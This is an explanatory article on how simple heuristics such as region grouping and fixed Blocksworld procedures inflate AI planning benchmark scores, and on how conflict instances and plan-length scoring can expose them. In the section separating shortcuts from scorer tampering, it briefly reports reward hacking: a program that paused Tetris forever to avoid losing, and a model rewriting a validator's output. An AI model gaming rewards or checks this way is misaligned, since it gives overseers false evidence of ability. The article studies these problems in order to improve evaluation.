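# Shortcut solutions in planning benchmarks: how simple heuristics inflate scores, and how to detect and control them

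## What a planning score is meant to show

In artificial intelligence, planning is the problem of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting situation to a stated goal. A planning benchmark is a collection of such problems with an automatic scorer, and researchers use it to compare how well different systems plan. Many of the systems tested are now large language models, the text-trained networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A high score can mislead when the tasks in a benchmark share some simple structure. A system may then produce correct plans by using a shortcut, a rule of thumb that fits the structure, without the forethought the benchmark is meant to measure.

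### Tasks, plans and validators

A planning task consists of a starting state, a set of actions and a goal. *Position* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard formal version, in which every action applies only in certain states, has a cost, and turns the current state into exactly one next state. A solution is a sequence of applicable actions that leads from the starting state to a goal state.

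*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) includes a planning problem that is about as small as possible. Three blocks called a, b and c sit side by side on a table, and the goal is to have a on top of b. Stacking a on b solves it in one action. The problem comes from Blocksworld, a family of block-stacking tasks that planning researchers have used for decades. The hand that moves the blocks can hold only one at a time and can pick up only a block with nothing on it. Benchmarks often add constraints that apply to the whole plan, such as a spending limit for a trip. For the three blocks, a constraint might be that c must stay where it is.

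A plan is any sequence of actions that a system proposes for the task. It is valid if someone could carry out every step in order and the result would meet the goal and all the constraints. "Stack a on b" is valid, and so is "stack a on c, then move a onto b", although it wastes a step. "Stack c on b, then stack a on b" would be invalid even without the constraint on c, because c is already on top of b at the second step.

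A validator is a program that makes this check. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) checks every plan with VAL, a validator from the International Planning Competition that reads tasks written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, 2026) uses its own validator for puzzles in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four board with one gap. The program replays the proposed moves from the starting board and stops at the first illegal one without repairing it. It passes a plan only if the last move leaves the board in the goal position, so a plan that reaches the goal and then moves away from it fails. A model's validity score is the share of tasks for which its plan passes.

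The check covers only the plan, so two systems that submit the same moves get the same score, even if one compared thousands of alternatives and the other copied the answer from a book.

Validity also doesn't show how good a plan is. An optimal plan is a valid plan with the lowest possible cost, which means the fewest actions if all actions have the same cost. Scoring optimality requires knowing the optimum, which Cheng and Ling get from a counting argument. They add up how far each tile is from its goal cell. One move shifts one tile by one cell, so the total can fall by at most one per move, and no solution can have fewer moves than the total. They then keep only boards for which they have a solution of exactly that length. This restricts the puzzles to those with an optimal solution in which every move brings a tile closer to its goal cell, so no board requires moving a tile away from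 its goal.

A model can produce valid plans much more often than optimal ones. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) asked Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro to plan how to dig wanted blocks out of several towers and stack them into one. Removing each covering block takes two actions, and so does placing each wanted block after the first. Stacking three wanted blocks with two, three and no blocks on top of them therefore takes at least 2 × 5 + 2 × 2 = 14 actions. With one wanted block per tower, the model gave valid plans for about 58% of tasks and optimal plans for 21%. With two per tower, where digging out one wanted block could disturb another, the optimal share fell to 10%, but the validity score stayed at about 58% and so did not reflect the drop.

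### Plan validity and construct validity

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability its makers say it measures. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, takes the idea from a 1955 paper by the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who worked on traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI benchmarks by breaking each one into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for the phenomenon, a metric that scores the task, and a claim based on the result. For a planning benchmark, the phenomenon might be the ability to look several steps ahead, the task might be stacking blocks, the metric might be the share of valid plans, and the claim might be that a model can plan. A good validator makes the metric accurate, but it doesn't establish whether these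 block-stacking tasks require looking ahead.

Their example is the AIME, an American school mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score on it would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, even if every answer were graded correctly. Benchmark makers often seem to overlook this problem. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024 and found that 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Kearns observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were abilities.

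The word "planning" may also cover more than one ability. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 1,040 questions of eight kinds about planning tasks and fitted the answers with statistical models from educational testing. Their preferred statistical model has two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and gives each question a difficulty on both scales, b₁ and b₂. The chance of a right answer is σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because the terms are multiplied, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. One ability seems to be judging which actions a state allows and what they change, and the other seems to be judging whether a goal is reachable and what every route to it must pass through. Larger models and longer written reasoning improved judgments about single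 actions but did little for judgments about reachability. These results are a reason not to treat an average score as a measure of one ability, though the models were all small open ones, with at most 27 billion parameters, and the pattern may not hold for the strongest systems.

### Shortcuts

If every task in a block-stacking benchmark starts with all the blocks on the table, a rule that stacks each block in turn, from the bottom of the goal tower up, will get full marks without checking whether one action interferes with another. The rule fails on a task that starts with c on top of b, because its first step, putting a on b, is illegal while c is there.

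The rule is a heuristic, a simple rule that often gives a good answer without examining the alternatives. Heuristics are not bad in themselves, and planning programs depend on them. A heuristic is a shortcut for a given benchmark if it scores well on the benchmark's tasks but fails on tasks that need the intended reasoning, which is the kind of thinking the authors say their tasks require. A cue in the wording of a task can also be a shortcut.

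The best-known early case is Clever Hans, a horse that drew crowds in Germany around 1904 by answering arithmetic questions with taps of his hoof. A commission of thirteen, including a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo, looked for trickery and found none. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reports that the horse got 50 of 56 answers right when the questioner was in view and 2 of 35 when the questioner was out of sight. Hans also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Questioners unknowingly tensed up as the taps neared the right number and relaxed at the last tap, which was the horse's signal to stop. Critics have pointed out that Pfungst never managed to make Hans stop at a wrong number by giving the signal there, a test that would have set the cue against the correct answer.

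Machine-learning researchers had long used the horse's name for similar failures when Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped these and other cases under the name "shortcut learning". The paper is now dated, and most of its cases come from image recognition, but its central demonstration also applies to planning benchmarks. They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures made in the same way. When the shapes moved to other corners, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes. At least three rules fitted the original pictures (shape, position, and the number of white pixels,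 since the moons were smaller), and testing on more pictures of the same kind could not have shown which rule the network was using.

That explains why a shortcut differs from contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. The usual remedy for contamination is to write new tasks. Corrêa and colleagues generated 360, using the same ranges of sizes as the planning competition. New tasks make remembered answers unlikely, but most shortcuts still work on them because tasks generated in the same way share the same structure. The distinction is not always clear. Bean and colleagues also count memory of partial answers and closely related material as a threat, and a model trained on a hundred explanations of how to stack blocks has arguably learned the shortcut from its training data.

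For planning benchmarks, it is more useful to separate shortcuts from tampering with the scorer. A shortcut yields a plan that obeys the rules of the task, while a model that rewrites the validator's output may have no such plan. Geirhos and colleagues group the two together by counting reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its reward, as a kind of shortcut. They cite a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing.

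Ordinary errors, unlike shortcuts, don't follow a rule. A model that misreads a block's position will usually submit an invalid plan and lose the mark. If a benchmark author records a wrong answer, scores may shift up or down, but the mistake gives the model no rule it can apply to the next task.

### From score to ability

People who read a planning benchmark as evidence of ability rely on a short argument:

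1. The model scores high on the benchmark.
2. The benchmark's tasks require planning.
3. So the model plans.

Tampering and faulty scorers undermine the claim that the model scores high, at least if a high score means that its plans are valid. A shortcut leaves the score intact but undermines the claim that the tasks require planning. The score then no longer supports the conclusion that the model can plan, though that conclusion may still be true. A person who can plan well will also use the bottom-up rule if they notice that all the blocks start on the table.

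A high score is evidence that a model plans to the extent that planners are more likely than non-planners to reach it. If nine in ten planners would reach it but only one in ten non-planners would, the score favours planning by nine to one. If a shortcut lets nine in ten non-planners reach it too, the ratio drops to one to one, and the score is no longer evidence either way.

To show that the ability is missing, one has to block the shortcut and test again, as Pfungst did when he hid the questioner from the horse. Even then, the score may fall for some other reason, such as unfamiliar wording. Geirhos and colleagues recommend not crediting a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut explains the result well enough, a cautious default adapted from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's rule for interpreting animal behaviour. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the network has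 the ability. Geirhos and colleagues state that they do not mean networks cannot acquire such abilities.

Neither long plans nor the failure of conventional planning programs shows that a set of tasks requires planning. In the offline tests of *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), the second easiest of five task types was Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms and the long plans repeat a simple pattern. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved all 48 Blocksworld tasks and all 48 Gripper tasks in a set chosen to be hard for conventional planning programs, one of which solved 13 and 7 respectively within the time limit. General-purpose search slows down as the number of possible states grows, but a system that knows the repeating pattern in Gripper, or the fixed two-stage procedure that Katz and colleagues describe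 for Blocksworld, does not need to search.

The best current models do well on many standard planning tasks, by whatever method. In Cheng and Ling's tests of October 2026, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 each gave valid plans in all 960 sliding-puzzle trials without tools. The prompt asked for the shortest plan, but only 26.7%, 24.0% and 10.1% of their answers, respectively, were that short. The models still struggle with other tasks. On *MindTopo*, a benchmark of spatial puzzles from September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 81.87% of the easy planning episodes, compared with 99.87% for people, and 17.73% of the hard ones.

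## Grouping by region: a worked example

The bottom-up stacking rule works because every task in its benchmark starts from the same position. Travel tasks may instead share structure in their maps, which is harder to notice. The example below is invented and uses small numbers.

### Nine cities and two flights

A traveller wants to visit nine cities. A, B and C are in one region; D, E and F are in a second; and G, H and I are in a third. Trains run within each region, and travelling between regions takes a flight. A plan is a sequence of cities, and it is valid if it visits each of the nine exactly once with at most two flights. The traveller may start and finish anywhere.

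Nine cities have 9! = 362,880 possible orders. Seeing all three regions takes at least two flights, so a valid plan has exactly two. That leaves no flight for going back to a region, so the three cities of each region must come one after another. There are 3! = 6 ways to order the regions and 3! = 6 ways to order the cities inside each one. The number of valid orders is therefore

3! × (3!)³ = 6 × 216 = 1,296,

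or 1 in 280. The alphabetical order A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H, I is one of them. Swapping C and D makes it invalid, because the traveller then flies from B to D, back to C, out again to E and finally from F to G, which is four flights.

A program that picks orders at random would pass about 0.36% of the time, while one that groups cities by region would always pass. The second program looks up each city's region, sorts the list by region and prints it, without counting flights or comparing routes. It would also always pass with ninety cities in thirty regions and a limit of 29 flights, where there are far too many orders to check them all.

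### A trip that grouping cannot solve

Now suppose the traveller lands in A and has a ticket home from B. The plan must start with A and end with B, and the limit rises to three flights. Trips like this are common because people often arrive and leave through the same part of a country.

The traveller starts in the first region, has to see the other two and must then come back, which takes at least three flights. With none to spare, the second and third regions must each form an unbroken block. The blocks can come in either order (2 ways), and each has 3! = 6 internal orders. The only other choice is where to put C. It can come straight after A or straight before B (2 ways), because a visit to C in the middle of the trip would take at least one more flight. That gives

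2 × 3! × 3! × 2 = 144

valid orders, such as A, C, D, E, F, G, H, I, B.

Pure grouping cannot solve this task. It keeps A, B and C together, so if A comes first, B comes third at the latest, but B must come ninth. The extra flight doesn't help the grouping program. A successful planner has to recognize at the outset that a constraint at the end of the trip requires splitting the first region. A task like this, on which the shortcut and the intended reasoning lead to different answers, is called a conflict instance.

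In one sense, the second task is easier than the first. Once A and B are in place, the other seven cities have 7! = 5,040 orders, of which 1 in 35 is valid. A random guesser who respected the two fixed cities would therefore succeed eight times as often as on the first task. This makes the rarity of valid plans a poor guide to how much planning a task needs.

A simple rule can still solve the second task. A program could set B aside, group the other eight cities starting from A, and add B at the end. This always works and takes only a line or two more code. Success on the second task therefore rules out pure grouping as the explanation, but not grouping with a patch for fixed endpoints. If all the difficult tasks in a benchmark had this form, the patched rule would be a shortcut for the whole benchmark.

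### What grouping does to a headline score

Suppose a benchmark has 100 trips and grouping can solve 80 of them. The grouping program scores 80%, and a model scores 82%. If the model solved all 80 groupable trips, it solved only 2 of the other 20, or 10%.

The general formula is

S = p·a + (1 − p)·c.

Here S is the headline validity score and p is the share of tasks that the shortcut solves. A solver's validity score is a on those tasks and c on the rest. For the grouping program, a = 1 and c = 0, so S = p. For the model, 0.82 = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × c, so c = 0.1.

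That calculation assumes a = 1, but we can't confirm this from the headline score alone. Models also lose marks on groupable trips, for instance by leaving out a city. Every row below gives a score of 82%.

| Groupable trips solved (of 80) | Other trips solved (of 20) | a | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2 | 100% | 10% |
| 76 | 6 | 95% | 30% |
| 72 | 10 | 90% | 50% |
| 62 | 20 | 77.5% | 100% |

The model in the last row makes careless mistakes on easy trips but solves every difficult one. Only the model in the first row behaves like a grouping program that also solves a few difficult trips. So 10% is the lowest value of c that fits the score, and a benchmark author would need to report results for easy and difficult trips separately to show the actual value.

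The lowest possible c depends heavily on p. If only half of the trips were groupable, a score of 82% would mean that the model had solved at least 64% of the others, since (0.82 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.64. The same score on two benchmarks can therefore support very different conclusions.

A large p also hides progress. With p = 0.8, a model that improves from 10% to 60% on the difficult trips gains only ten points overall, from 82% to 92%. A model that improves from 10% to 20% gains two points, which is well within the chance variation of a 100-task benchmark.

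### Do language models group by region?

There are good reasons to expect a model to group cities by region. If A, B and C are Lisbon, Porto and Seville, their names are enough to place them near one another. Guidebooks usually cover a country one region at a time, as do many published itineraries. Training on such text exposes a model to many examples of neighbouring cities named together, often in an order that someone could travel.

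Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, compared language models' representations of city and country names with the real map. The models held limited geographic information, though larger ones held more, and the comparison suggests that they learned it from which words occur together. In *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?* (2023), models named physically closer places when the prompt asked for places "near" a given city than when it said "far". They sometimes made mistakes when the prompt left out the state, probably because several American cities share a name. These are old results from much weaker models than today's, so they are best read as a minimum for what current models know. Some benchmark makers already remove place names as a cue. *KG-LLM-Bench* (2025), which tests reasoning over networks of facts, replaces real countries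 with invented ones so that models cannot use what they know about the real countries.

In *Exploring the True Potential*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can use their knowledge of where cities are to order a trip. The task was the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of places. They gave three models the names of well-known US cities, the coordinates, or both. GPT-4 did markedly worse with names alone, while Gemini and GPT-3.5 did about equally well in all three conditions. They concluded that the models could not turn their knowledge of where cities are into a useful strategy. That counts against the idea that names are enough, at least for the models of the time. But finding the shortest route depends on fairly exact distances, while grouping requires only a rough idea of which cities belong together, so a model that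 fails at routing could still group cities by region.

No published study seems to have measured how often language models order cities by region, or to have scored a grouping program on a multi-city trip benchmark. The share p is therefore unknown for the main travel benchmarks, and the 80% above is an assumption. The share may not be high. For example, *NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) restricts trips to a list of direct flights, which may not follow regional boundaries.

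The closest measurement for language models comes from *ItinBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which had models plan trips of two to four days in Philadelphia and counted how often each plan moved between clusters of nearby attractions, compared with the best arrangement. When the models got addresses and coordinates and a request for a short route, GPT-4o's plans exceeded the best arrangement's count by 127% and those of OpenAI's o1 by 49%. When the prompt also listed which attractions belonged to which cluster, the excess fell to 53% and 7%. Mistral Large hardly benefited from the lists, and Llama 3.1 8B did slightly worse with them. So none of the four models grouped attractions well on its own. The size of the lists' effect is uncertain, because the prompts that included them also contained a shorter, pre-filtered choice of attractions. The models are also about two years old,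 and attractions a few streets apart are harder to sort by name than cities such as Lisbon and Oslo.

A model may also produce grouped routes without representing regions. It can do so by always going to the nearest unvisited city, if any two cities in the same region are closer together than any two in different regions. This rule then finishes each region before starting the next, so it solves the first nine-city task every time. It also solves the second task if B is held back for the end.

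*AlgoTrace* (Lippl, McGee et al., 2025) provides direct evidence that some models use this rule. The study recorded the internal activity of Microsoft's Phi-4 while it worked on travelling salesman problems and sorted the activity into 50 recurring patterns, one of which was associated with choosing the nearest neighbour. Adding that pattern back into the network as it worked raised the share of nearest-neighbour routes by up to 56% over the baseline, so the pattern seems to help cause the behaviour. The pattern occurred more often in Phi-4-Reasoning, a version with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. The original Phi-4's responses were either brute-force searches through many routes or random guesses that it did not try to improve.

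*Path planning and optimization in the traveling salesman problem* (Wiener, Ehbauer and Mallot, 2006) directly tests whether people group places by region when planning a route. The researchers set up 25 places in a room, each marked with a symbol, and gave people "shopping lists" of symbols to visit by the shortest round trip. For each strategy they suspected people of using, they designed some tasks where it gives the best route and others where it doesn't. When the nearest-neighbour rule gave a poor route, people did better than the rule, so they were not simply following it. In a second experiment, on the effect of regions, people preferred a longer route when the shortest one crossed more boundaries between regions. Wiener and colleagues infer that people first plan a rough route from region to region and fill in the details as they walk, which saves effort and memory.

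### Is grouping just good planning?

A travel agent might defend grouping by region as good planning, because sorting nine cities takes a few seconds and comparing all 362,880 orders would waste time.

Professional route planners do much the same thing deliberately. NEO, an optimisation research group at the University of Málaga, describes "cluster first, route second" methods, which divide the stops into clusters once and then find a vehicle route for each cluster. One of the oldest is Gillett and Miller's sweep algorithm, from *A Heuristic Algorithm for the Vehicle-Dispatch Problem* (1974). It groups stops by their direction from the depot, much as a clock hand would meet them, within limits on each vehicle's load and distance, and then tries to shorten the routes. If the number of stops per route stays about the same, computation grows only in proportion to the total number of stops. According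 to Cordeau (2002), such methods were common in practice because exact methods could not reliably solve problems with more than about 50 customers, and because the early heuristics emphasised finding a workable plan quickly and improving it afterwards.

But these delivery-planning methods also have to form the clusters, whereas the nine-city program is given its regions. Fisher and Jaikumar's 1981 method, which NEO also describes, picks a starting point for each cluster, estimates the cost of adding each customer to each cluster, and solves an optimisation problem to assign the customers.

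The order inside each cluster also matters when the aim is a short route. In *COMPASS*, Greenberg, Linsenmaier and colleagues (2026) study deliveries in which a driver must visit zones in a fixed order and finish each one before starting the next. Joining up the shortest path through each zone can produce a route far from the best one. The shortest path through a zone may end on the wrong side for the next, and a change in one zone can alter the best path through another that isn't next to it. So even when the task requires grouping, a good planner has to look beyond the current group. The nine-city validator counts only flights, so it accepts any order inside a region, including one that doubles back across it. If the task asked for the shortest route, the grouping program would still produce valid plans but would often miss the optimal one.

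The travel agent is right that grouping is a legitimate way to solve the first task. A model that groups has produced a valid plan with little computation and deserves the mark. But people infer too much from the score. Solving all 80 groupable trips is good evidence that a model can arrange trips whose cities fall into separate regions, but weak evidence that it can handle a trip in which the last stop affects the first choice, because a program that cannot do this at all would have solved the same 80.

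A stronger version of the objection is that choosing a simple rule that suits the task is part of planning well. That is true if the system does choose the rule. When a trip must start in A and finish in B, grouping no longer works, and a system that chooses its method would switch to another one, while a system that can only group would fail. Both get the same score on trips where grouping works, so crediting a model with this kind of judgement requires results from trips where it doesn't.

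Animal research has used the same reasoning. Wiener and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment in which Gallistel and Cramer put food at the corners of a diamond and let vervet monkeys collect it. They put food at the starting corner only after the monkey had left, so it had to return there to get all the food. Going to the nearest food each time (the nearest-neighbour rule) would have led to a longer route, but the monkeys generally took the shortest one. Gallistel and Cramer concluded that the monkeys were planning three steps ahead. If the nearest-neighbour rule had also given the shortest route, the same success would not have supported that conclusion.

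Failure on the difficult trips also needs careful interpretation, because a model that fails may still be able to plan. People in Wiener and colleagues' second experiment chose longer routes to cross fewer boundaries, but that doesn't show they were unable to plan. They may have preferred a route that was easier to remember. *Get the unbalance right*, a 2026 article on how people use external aids to memory, offers a similar explanation. People simplify the problem by finding regions or clusters when they have to keep the locations in mind, but can sketch a route through all the locations at once when these stand out on the map. A model that groups when it shouldn't may likewise be relying on a habit, and might do better if the prompt pointed out the fixed endpoints.

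If most real trips can be grouped, a benchmark in which 80% can be is a fair sample for predicting how useful a model will be. A travel company whose customers book the same mix of trips can expect about 82% of the model's plans to be valid, whatever method the model uses. The prediction holds only for that mix. If only 30% of another company's trips can be grouped, because most of its customers arrive and leave through the same region, a model with a = 1 and c = 0.1 would score 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37%.

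## Task types that one fixed procedure solves

Grouping by region solved 80 of the 100 trips in the invented benchmark, leaving 20 that could still distinguish a planner from a program that only groups. But for some standard types of planning task, of which Blocksworld is the best known, a short procedure gives a valid plan for every task, however large. A system can therefore get a perfect validity score just by following the procedure without mistakes.

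### Two stages for any arrangement of blocks

Blocksworld goes back to SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's 1971 program, which rearranged blocks in response to typed English commands, as *Photo-Realistic Blocksworld Dataset* (2018) recounts. The usual modern version has four actions, which *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark for language models, describes in everyday English: pick up a block from the table, unstack a block from another block, put a block on the table, and stack a block on another block. Moving a block takes two actions, one to lift it and one to place it. The hand can stack a block only on one with nothing on it, and the table has room for every block.

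The following procedure solves every task:

1. Take all the towers apart from the top, putting each block on the table.
2. Build the goal towers from the bottom up.

Neither stage can get stuck, because every tower has a top block that the hand can lift, and once all the blocks are on the table, nothing covers any of them. The procedure never compares two options. Gupta and Nau (1992) note in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* that it moves no block more than twice and that planning time grows only in proportion to task size.

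Suppose A is on B, B is on C, and C and D are on the table. The goal is to have A on D and B on C. The shortest plan has two actions: unstack A from B, then stack A on D. The two-stage procedure takes eight. It puts A and B on the table (four actions), then puts B back on C (two), even though B was already there at the start, and puts A on D (two).

A more careful version leaves correctly placed blocks alone. *Blocks World Revisited* (Slaney and Thiébaux, 2001) calls it "Unstack-Stack". In the example, it puts A on the table, picks it up again and stacks it on D, which takes four actions.

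Only the careful version always produces a plan at most twice as long as the shortest one. A block counts as correctly placed if it and everything beneath it, down to the table, are where the goal requires. A correctly placed block therefore never sits on a misplaced one, and the careful version never has to move it. If q of the m blocks start out correctly placed, any plan must move each of the other m − q blocks at least once. The careful version moves each of them at most twice, so it needs at most 2(m − q) moves. Gupta and Nau use the same count to prove the bound for a similar method.

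The plain procedure has no such limit, because it also moves the q blocks that a shortest plan may leave alone. If only the top block of an eleven-block tower has to go onto D, the shortest plan still has two actions, but the plain procedure takes 40. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) attributes the factor of two to the plain procedure, but the four-block example refutes this.

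The difference matters less on random tasks, where most blocks start misplaced. According to *Planning by Rewriting* (2011), Slaney and Thiébaux found in 1996 that unstack-stack plans averaged about 1.22 times the length of the shortest plans.

### Why a shortest plan is hard to find

Computer scientists call a problem easy if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Finding a valid Blocksworld plan is easy in this sense, but Gupta and Nau proved that finding a shortest one is NP-hard. A polynomial-time method for finding shortest plans would also give one for a very large family of other problems, and nobody has found such a method for any of them.

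The difficulty comes from deadlocks. Suppose A is on C and B is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and B on C. Neither A nor B can go straight to its final place, because each is on the block where the other must go. One of them has to be moved to the table first. In this small task, either choice gives a shortest plan of three moves.

In a larger task, one block can belong to several deadlocks, and the choice of which blocks to set aside affects the length of the plan. Gupta and Nau give an example with thirteen blocks and six deadlocks where moving the block that breaks the most deadlocks makes the plan longer. Moving block j to the table breaks three deadlocks, while moving a, d or g breaks two. But a, d and g each have to go to the table anyway, to make room for another block underneath, and those three moves together break all six deadlocks. The shortest plan has 15 moves, and every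 plan that puts j on the table has at least 16.

To find the shortest plan, a planner thus has to find the smallest set of blocks that breaks every deadlock. Gupta and Nau show that this is as hard as the known NP-hard problem of removing as few arrows as possible from a network so that no loops remain.

If a task has no deadlocks, even a shortest plan is easy to find. Gupta and Nau's method always finds one by moving a block straight to its final place whenever it can, and putting a block on the table only if the block belongs there or nothing else is possible.

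Sussman's anomaly, long a textbook example of why planning is difficult, is one such task. Block C starts on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A program that completes either half of the goal first has to undo it to complete the other. Still, the direct-move rule and the plain two-stage procedure both solve the task in three moves.

### Procedures for other task types

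The two-stage procedure is a generalized policy, a fixed procedure that solves every task of a given type without search. *Learning General Policies from Small Examples Without Supervision* (Francès, Bonet and Geffner, 2021) expresses such policies as rules about a few features of the current state. For example, a policy for clearing everything off a block x depends only on whether the hand is holding something and how many blocks are above x. If the hand is empty, it picks up a block from above x. If the hand is full, it puts the block down anywhere except above x. These two rules work for any number of blocks.

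In their Delivery domain, a truck collects packages scattered over a grid and takes them one at a time to a target cell. Four rules are enough for each package:

- If the truck is empty and away from the package, drive closer to it.
- If the truck is empty and at the package, pick it up.
- If the truck is carrying the package and is away from the target, drive closer to the target.
- If the truck is carrying the package and is at the target, drop it.

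Nearly the same rules solve Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms, and Miconic, in which a lift takes passengers to their floors. The lift can fetch one passenger, deliver them and then go for the next. No simple policy of this kind is known for Sokoban, in which the player pushes crates through a warehouse. The player cannot pull the crates back, so a single push can make the goal unreachable. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

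A generalized policy need not give short plans. For example, fetching packages one at a time in any order can waste a lot of driving. *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (2023) defines two standards. A policy solves a class of tasks if following it always leads to the goal, and solves the class optimally if it also always takes the minimum number of steps. Francès and colleagues point out that many domains have a compact policy that solves them but none that solves them optimally. Their program looks for the simplest rules that solve a handful of small tasks, without seeing any solutions, and accepts plans up to twice as long as necessary. It found general policies for several benchmark domains, so small examples alone can be enough to learn a procedure that works at every size.

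Whether such a procedure is a shortcut depends on what people infer from the score. The procedure never fails in Blocksworld, so it isn't a shortcut if they conclude only that the model can solve Blocksworld. It is a shortcut if they conclude that the model can plan, because it is useless in Sokoban or on a trip with fixed endpoints. Katz and colleagues likewise warn against generalizing from success on such domains to planning as a whole.

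### Knowing the procedure and carrying it out

In 2024, language models often failed at Blocksworld even when the prompt explained what to do. Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus on 261 tasks in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower. Stacking the blocks in order from the bottom up solves every task, but GPT-4 solved 3.8% of them without examples.

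The researchers then added worked examples with the reasoning written out (chain-of-thought prompting). Examples of the stacking rule raised GPT-4's score to 59.3%, and examples of the full two-stage procedure raised it to 51.3%. The example towers were two or three blocks high, and accuracy fell quickly as the test towers grew, up to 20 blocks. A system that had learned the rule should have kept applying it to taller towers, so Stechly and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns in the examples.

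They also argue that only very specific examples help much. Their own figures fit this claim less well. The two-stage examples apply to any Blocksworld task, yet they did nearly as well as the stacking examples for GPT-4 and better for Claude 3 Opus (37.1% against 24.5%).

Newer models have surpassed these results. Bohnet and colleagues cite the 2025 tests by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, in which leading models produced valid plans for Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks, some of them 1,194 steps long. A low score in 2024 could mean that a model knew a suitable procedure but made mistakes carrying it out. Now that models can carry out a thousand steps correctly, a high validity score may mean only that a model followed the two-stage procedure accurately.

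### Scoring the length of plans

Plan length can distinguish between methods that all produce valid plans. PlanBench has a version of Blocksworld for this purpose, in which every action takes one minute and the model has to find the quickest plan. How well length separates the methods depends on the tasks, as each method's action counts show.

| Task | Plain procedure | Careful version | Direct-move rule | Shortest plan |
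|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack four loose blocks in one tower | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Sussman's anomaly | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Move A from B onto D, keep B on C | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Move the top of an eleven-block tower onto D | 40 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| A on C and B on D, to be exchanged | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Gupta and Nau's thirteen blocks | 36 | 36 | 30 or more | 30 |

All the methods solve the first two tasks optimally. On the next three, the plain procedure and the careful version give suboptimal plans, but the direct-move rule can still give optimal ones. That rule can give a suboptimal plan only on the thirteen-block task, and only if it happens to set aside the wrong block.

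Benchmark authors who want tasks of this last kind can generate them deliberately. Slaney and Thiébaux found that the hardest tasks with 100 blocks have around 14 towers. Many short towers produce few deadlocks, and a few tall towers produce small deadlocks that are easy to break. Benchmark authors also need to know the true optimum. Slaney and Thiébaux's web page *Blocks World* offers a specialized program that finds it for up to about 150 blocks.

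If the prompt doesn't ask for a short plan, a model that gives a long one is using its default method, which may not be the best it can do.

### Gemini 3 Pro on large block tasks

Bohnet and colleagues measured plan length on much larger tasks. They gave Gemini 3 Pro the rules in PDDL, one solved example and a new task, and had it dig wanted blocks out of towers. The four families of tasks grow in different ways:

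| Family | What grows | Tasks | Valid plans | Optimal plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Towers | Height of 12 towers, with one wanted block | 48 | 13 | 13 |
| Grand Challenge | Number of towers, their height and the number of wanted blocks | 33 | 16 | 16 |
| Harvest | Number of towers, with one wanted block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 |
| Interleaved Harvest | Number of towers, with two wanted blocks in each | 50 | 18 | 5 |

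The counts come from the paper's appendix and give validity scores of 33% and 36% for the two Harvest families, while the main text gives about 58%. The optimal shares, 21% and 10%, are the same in both places, so the contrast between the two families appears in both sets of figures.

One optimal plan in the Grand Challenge had 536 actions, and one in High Towers had 619. The model could not have found its optimal plans with the plain procedure. For 12 towers of about 130 blocks each, it gave an optimal plan of 257 actions, while taking all the towers apart would have needed more than 3,000.

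They do not rule out a slightly better procedure. For the Grand Challenge and Harvest, the lowest possible cost is

C = Σ 2·depth(b) + 2(|T| − 1),

where T is the set of wanted blocks, |T| is their number, depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of wanted block b, and the sum runs over all the wanted blocks. The first term is the cost of the digging and the second the cost of the stacking. Because no tower holds more than one wanted block, digging in one tower never interferes with another. A system can get the optimal plan by uncovering each wanted block, digging no deeper, and then stacking the wanted blocks in order. This is again a fixed two-stage procedure.

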